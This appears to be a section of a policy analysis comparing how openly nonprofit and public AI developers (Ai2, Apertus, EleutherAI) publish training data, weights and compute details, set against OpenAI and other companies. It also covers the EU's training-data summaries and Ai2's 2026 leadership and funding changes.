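Comparing OpenAI with other companies cannot show how much a leading developer would publish if it had stayed a nonprofit. The closest available comparisons are with three developers that never became businesses: the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, the Swiss public institutions that build the Apertus models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of an online volunteer group. All three publish far more about how they build models than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does. But they train much smaller models and sell little, so they would probably have few secrets worth keeping whatever their legal form.

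### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo 3

Ai2 has about 200 staff, and Olmo is its main family of language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 released what the paper calls the complete "model flow", meaning everything that went into building them.

The data is the most unusual part of the release. Ai2 published the mix of about 6 trillion tokens of text it trained on, the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the mix, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for researchers with little computing power. It also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so that outsiders can see when the model gained an ability. Ettinger and colleagues also report mishaps, including crashes, an unstable cluster and at least a day of lost training.

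| Item | Olmo 3 (Ai2) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Published in full | Not published |
| Training data | The text itself | Types of source and broad size ranges |
| Training code | Published | Not published |
| Weights | Final and intermediate versions | Not published |
| Training logs | Published | Not published |
| Computing power | Chips, days and estimated cost | Not published |
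| Tests of ability | Results, and code to repeat them | Results |
| Safety tests | None in the headline results | Long account, including unfavourable findings |

Ai2 discloses more than OpenAI in every row but the last. The headline results for Ai2's flagship model cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction-following, general knowledge and chat. OpenAI has more reason to report on dangerous abilities because its models have more of them, so the difference may be weak evidence of either developer's attitude to safety. Still, a nonprofit can be very open about its methods without publishing the most about risk.

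Publishing training data lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to trust. Ettinger and colleagues cite researchers who found that random rewards in reinforcement learning improved a model's test scores as much as correct ones did. One possible explanation was that the model had seen the test questions in its training data, but nobody could confirm this for models whose developers had kept the data secret. Ai2 therefore released a version of Olmo for such experiments, after removing overlaps between the reinforcement learning questions and the earlier training data.

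### Apertus and EleutherAI

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, build the Apertus language models with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The research programme behind them began with a public grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The first models came out in September 2025, and the larger one has 70 billion parameters.

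The October 2026 version can also interpret images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, data recipes and evaluation software that the project released. The project also published the charter that guides the model's behaviour, and the paper has a section on energy consumption, which most companies don't disclose. The project trains only on openly available data and leaves out sites that have asked AI developers not to collect their text, even if the site was copied before it made the request. This makes disclosure less risky, because copyright owners have little to sue over when anyone may use the listed sources.

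Before a release, the Apertus team tests by hand whether the model would help someone build weapons or abuse children. The team keeps the test criteria private because they could help such people, but it will provide a report of the review on request. Users must accept a usage policy before they download the models.

Xu and colleagues write that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is the models' limited ability, not their training to refuse. They add that a single risk that is both likely and serious could block a release. A public developer with a much more capable model might therefore keep the weights private for safety reasons, even if it had nothing to sell.

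EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. Companies such as Google and the cloud provider CoreWeave gave it computing power. It published its training dataset, the Pile, and released models with up to 20 billion parameters. In early 2023 it became a formal nonprofit, funded by donors including the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. That year it released Pythia, a set of models with up to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints. Ai2 says Pythia has been very useful to researchers, and it designed its Olmicro models, released in November 2026, as a more modern equivalent.

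EleutherAI published its data, code and weights for more than two years before it formally became a nonprofit, and it continued afterwards. Its members' purpose explains this better than its legal form does. They started the group to publish what OpenAI would not, and later chose a legal form that suited the work.

The Pile also shows that openness can cause problems for a nonprofit. It included Books3, the pirated books at issue in the authors' lawsuit against Meta. EleutherAI responded in 2025 with a new dataset made from public-domain and openly licensed text, and it continued to name its sources, whereas Meta stopped naming its own.

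### The 2026 study of training-data summaries

The EU requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form, so their disclosures can be compared. Blankvoort and colleagues, who had support from Mozilla, graded five of these summaries using a framework based on quality standards for software development. Apertus's summary was the best, Hugging Face's passed, and only Microsoft's, for Phi, failed.

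The study is a poor test of how corporate form affects disclosure, because it could cover only developers that had already published a summary, most of them from the open-source community. A company that believes in open source may have more in common with Apertus than with OpenAI. Hugging Face's result shows that a for-profit company can meet the standard.

The developers differ more clearly in when they published than in their grades. Apertus came with documentation in the EU's format in September 2025, a month after the duty took effect. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 came ten months later.

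Phi's failure suggests that small models are not always easy to be open about. Microsoft releases Phi's weights, but it made much of the models' training text with other AI models. If Phi is good for its size because of the choice of text, a full description of that text would give away the most valuable part. Microsoft may also simply have filled in the form badly.

### The objection from scale

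Nonprofits may publish so much because disclosure does them little competitive harm. A company that spends billions of dollars on a leading model would learn little from how a much weaker one was built, and a developer without paying customers has no sales to lose to an imitator.

The gap in computing power is large. These developers publish the size of their models and the number of training tokens, so anyone can apply the six-operations rule. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it gives:

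6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold in California's frontier AI law, 10²⁶ operations, is a useful minimum for the leading companies.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
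| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 7% |

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Ai2's first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour each. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.1 million OpenAI used on the same type of chip for the larger gpt-oss model, which it gave away. Ai2's figure leaves out salaries and most of the earlier research, but is in the same range as the $7 million to $10 million that Writer and IBM reported for their models. The most open companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index thus resemble Ai2 in scale, even though they have shareholders.

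Budgets differ even more than models do. Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, and $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for science, which is about $30 million a year. Anthropic's cloud contracts total around $450 billion, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, roughly 1,500 to 2,100 times as much. This ratio overstates the gap in training budgets, because Anthropic also needs those computers to serve its customers and Ai2 has other income. Still, Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation, could not pay Anthropic's cloud bill for a month.

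Ai2 has published some methods that were useful to companies, so having little to lose from disclosure cannot fully explain its openness. In late 2024, it described a way to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At the time, OpenAI was keeping its training method for o1 secret. Ai2's Olmo 3 came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. A company with a method that efficient would have had a reason to keep it secret.

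Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that in some cases 82% of the computing effort goes into exploratory work and only 18% into the final model. A rival that could use a published recipe to copy the result without repeating the exploration would need less than a fifth of the effort. Ai2 argues that this favors openness because the whole field can reuse the work, but it also gives a company that sells models a reason to keep its recipes secret.

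A developer's size also depends partly on its legal form. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire in March 2026 that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. If nonprofits stay small because they cannot sell shares, and small developers have less to hide, then nonprofit status indirectly increases openness. Comparing only developers of equal size would miss this effect, but it would still be the right way to assess whether a nonprofit with OpenAI's budget would publish its methods.

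### Ai2's change of leadership and funding in 2026

Hilf was explaining why Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and within weeks Microsoft had hired him for its superintelligence team. Microsoft also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that analyze images; and Sophie Lebrecht, the former chief operating officer.

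Funding was also a factor. GeekWire cited unnamed people who said the foundation that supports Ai2 was replacing its general annual funding with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation replied that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that its own plans were still under development.

Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the later stages of Olmo's training, left Ai2 around June. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he wrote that he had not managed to start another big project of that kind after Olmo 3. He also wrote that fully open recipes for those stages were about as far behind as ever and falling further behind.

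Ai2 kept publishing. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said on Ai2's website in May that open models "remain fundamental to what we do". In October the institute released new software for training large models. On 30 November it released Olmicro, which includes checkpoints, code, logs and test results for five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. A day later it released a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, along with its code and data (*Introducing DR Tulu 2*).

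These models are much smaller than the largest Olmo 3 model, so the upheaval may have reduced Ai2's ambitions more than its openness. AstaBrief, a model that writes scientific reports, may have been less open than Ai2's usual releases, because in October Ai2 described it as "open-weights", a term it normally distinguishes from "fully open". The change in funding may not have had its full effect yet, because Ai2 had already secured funding for all its 2026 programmes.

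### Cases that separate form from scale

Nonprofit and public developers sometimes withhold information too, even without shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the weights of its Falcon models in 2023 but published only about 600 billion tokens of its 5-trillion-token web dataset.

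Companies can be as open as Ai2 when they work at a similar scale. AMD, a publicly traded chipmaker, trained a model with 16 billion parameters on its own chips. It released checkpoints from every major stage, the data mix, the training code and the evaluation methods, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). AMD sells more chips if other developers learn to train models on them, so it can profit from publishing a recipe that a company selling models would hide.

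Nvidia provides slightly more than half of a $152 million funding package for Ai2, which has remained committed to full openness. This is a weak test of whether corporate money leads a nonprofit to withhold information, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models and gains when more people can do so.

Ai2's other corporate supporters also have little to lose from its openness. Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's free storage to nearly two petabytes in August (Ai2, 2026). *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for climate projections. Google competes with Ai2 in language models, but this money is for climate work. A better test would be a nonprofit whose main sponsor sold access to the nonprofit's models, as Microsoft did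 with OpenAI's.

Nobody has yet seen what a pure nonprofit would publish at the leading companies' scale, but Microsoft's hiring of the researchers who made Olmo fully open may provide a partial test. If they publish much less at Microsoft, their personal beliefs cannot be the main reason for Ai2's openness. That would not show whether Microsoft's legal form or the cost of its models made the difference.
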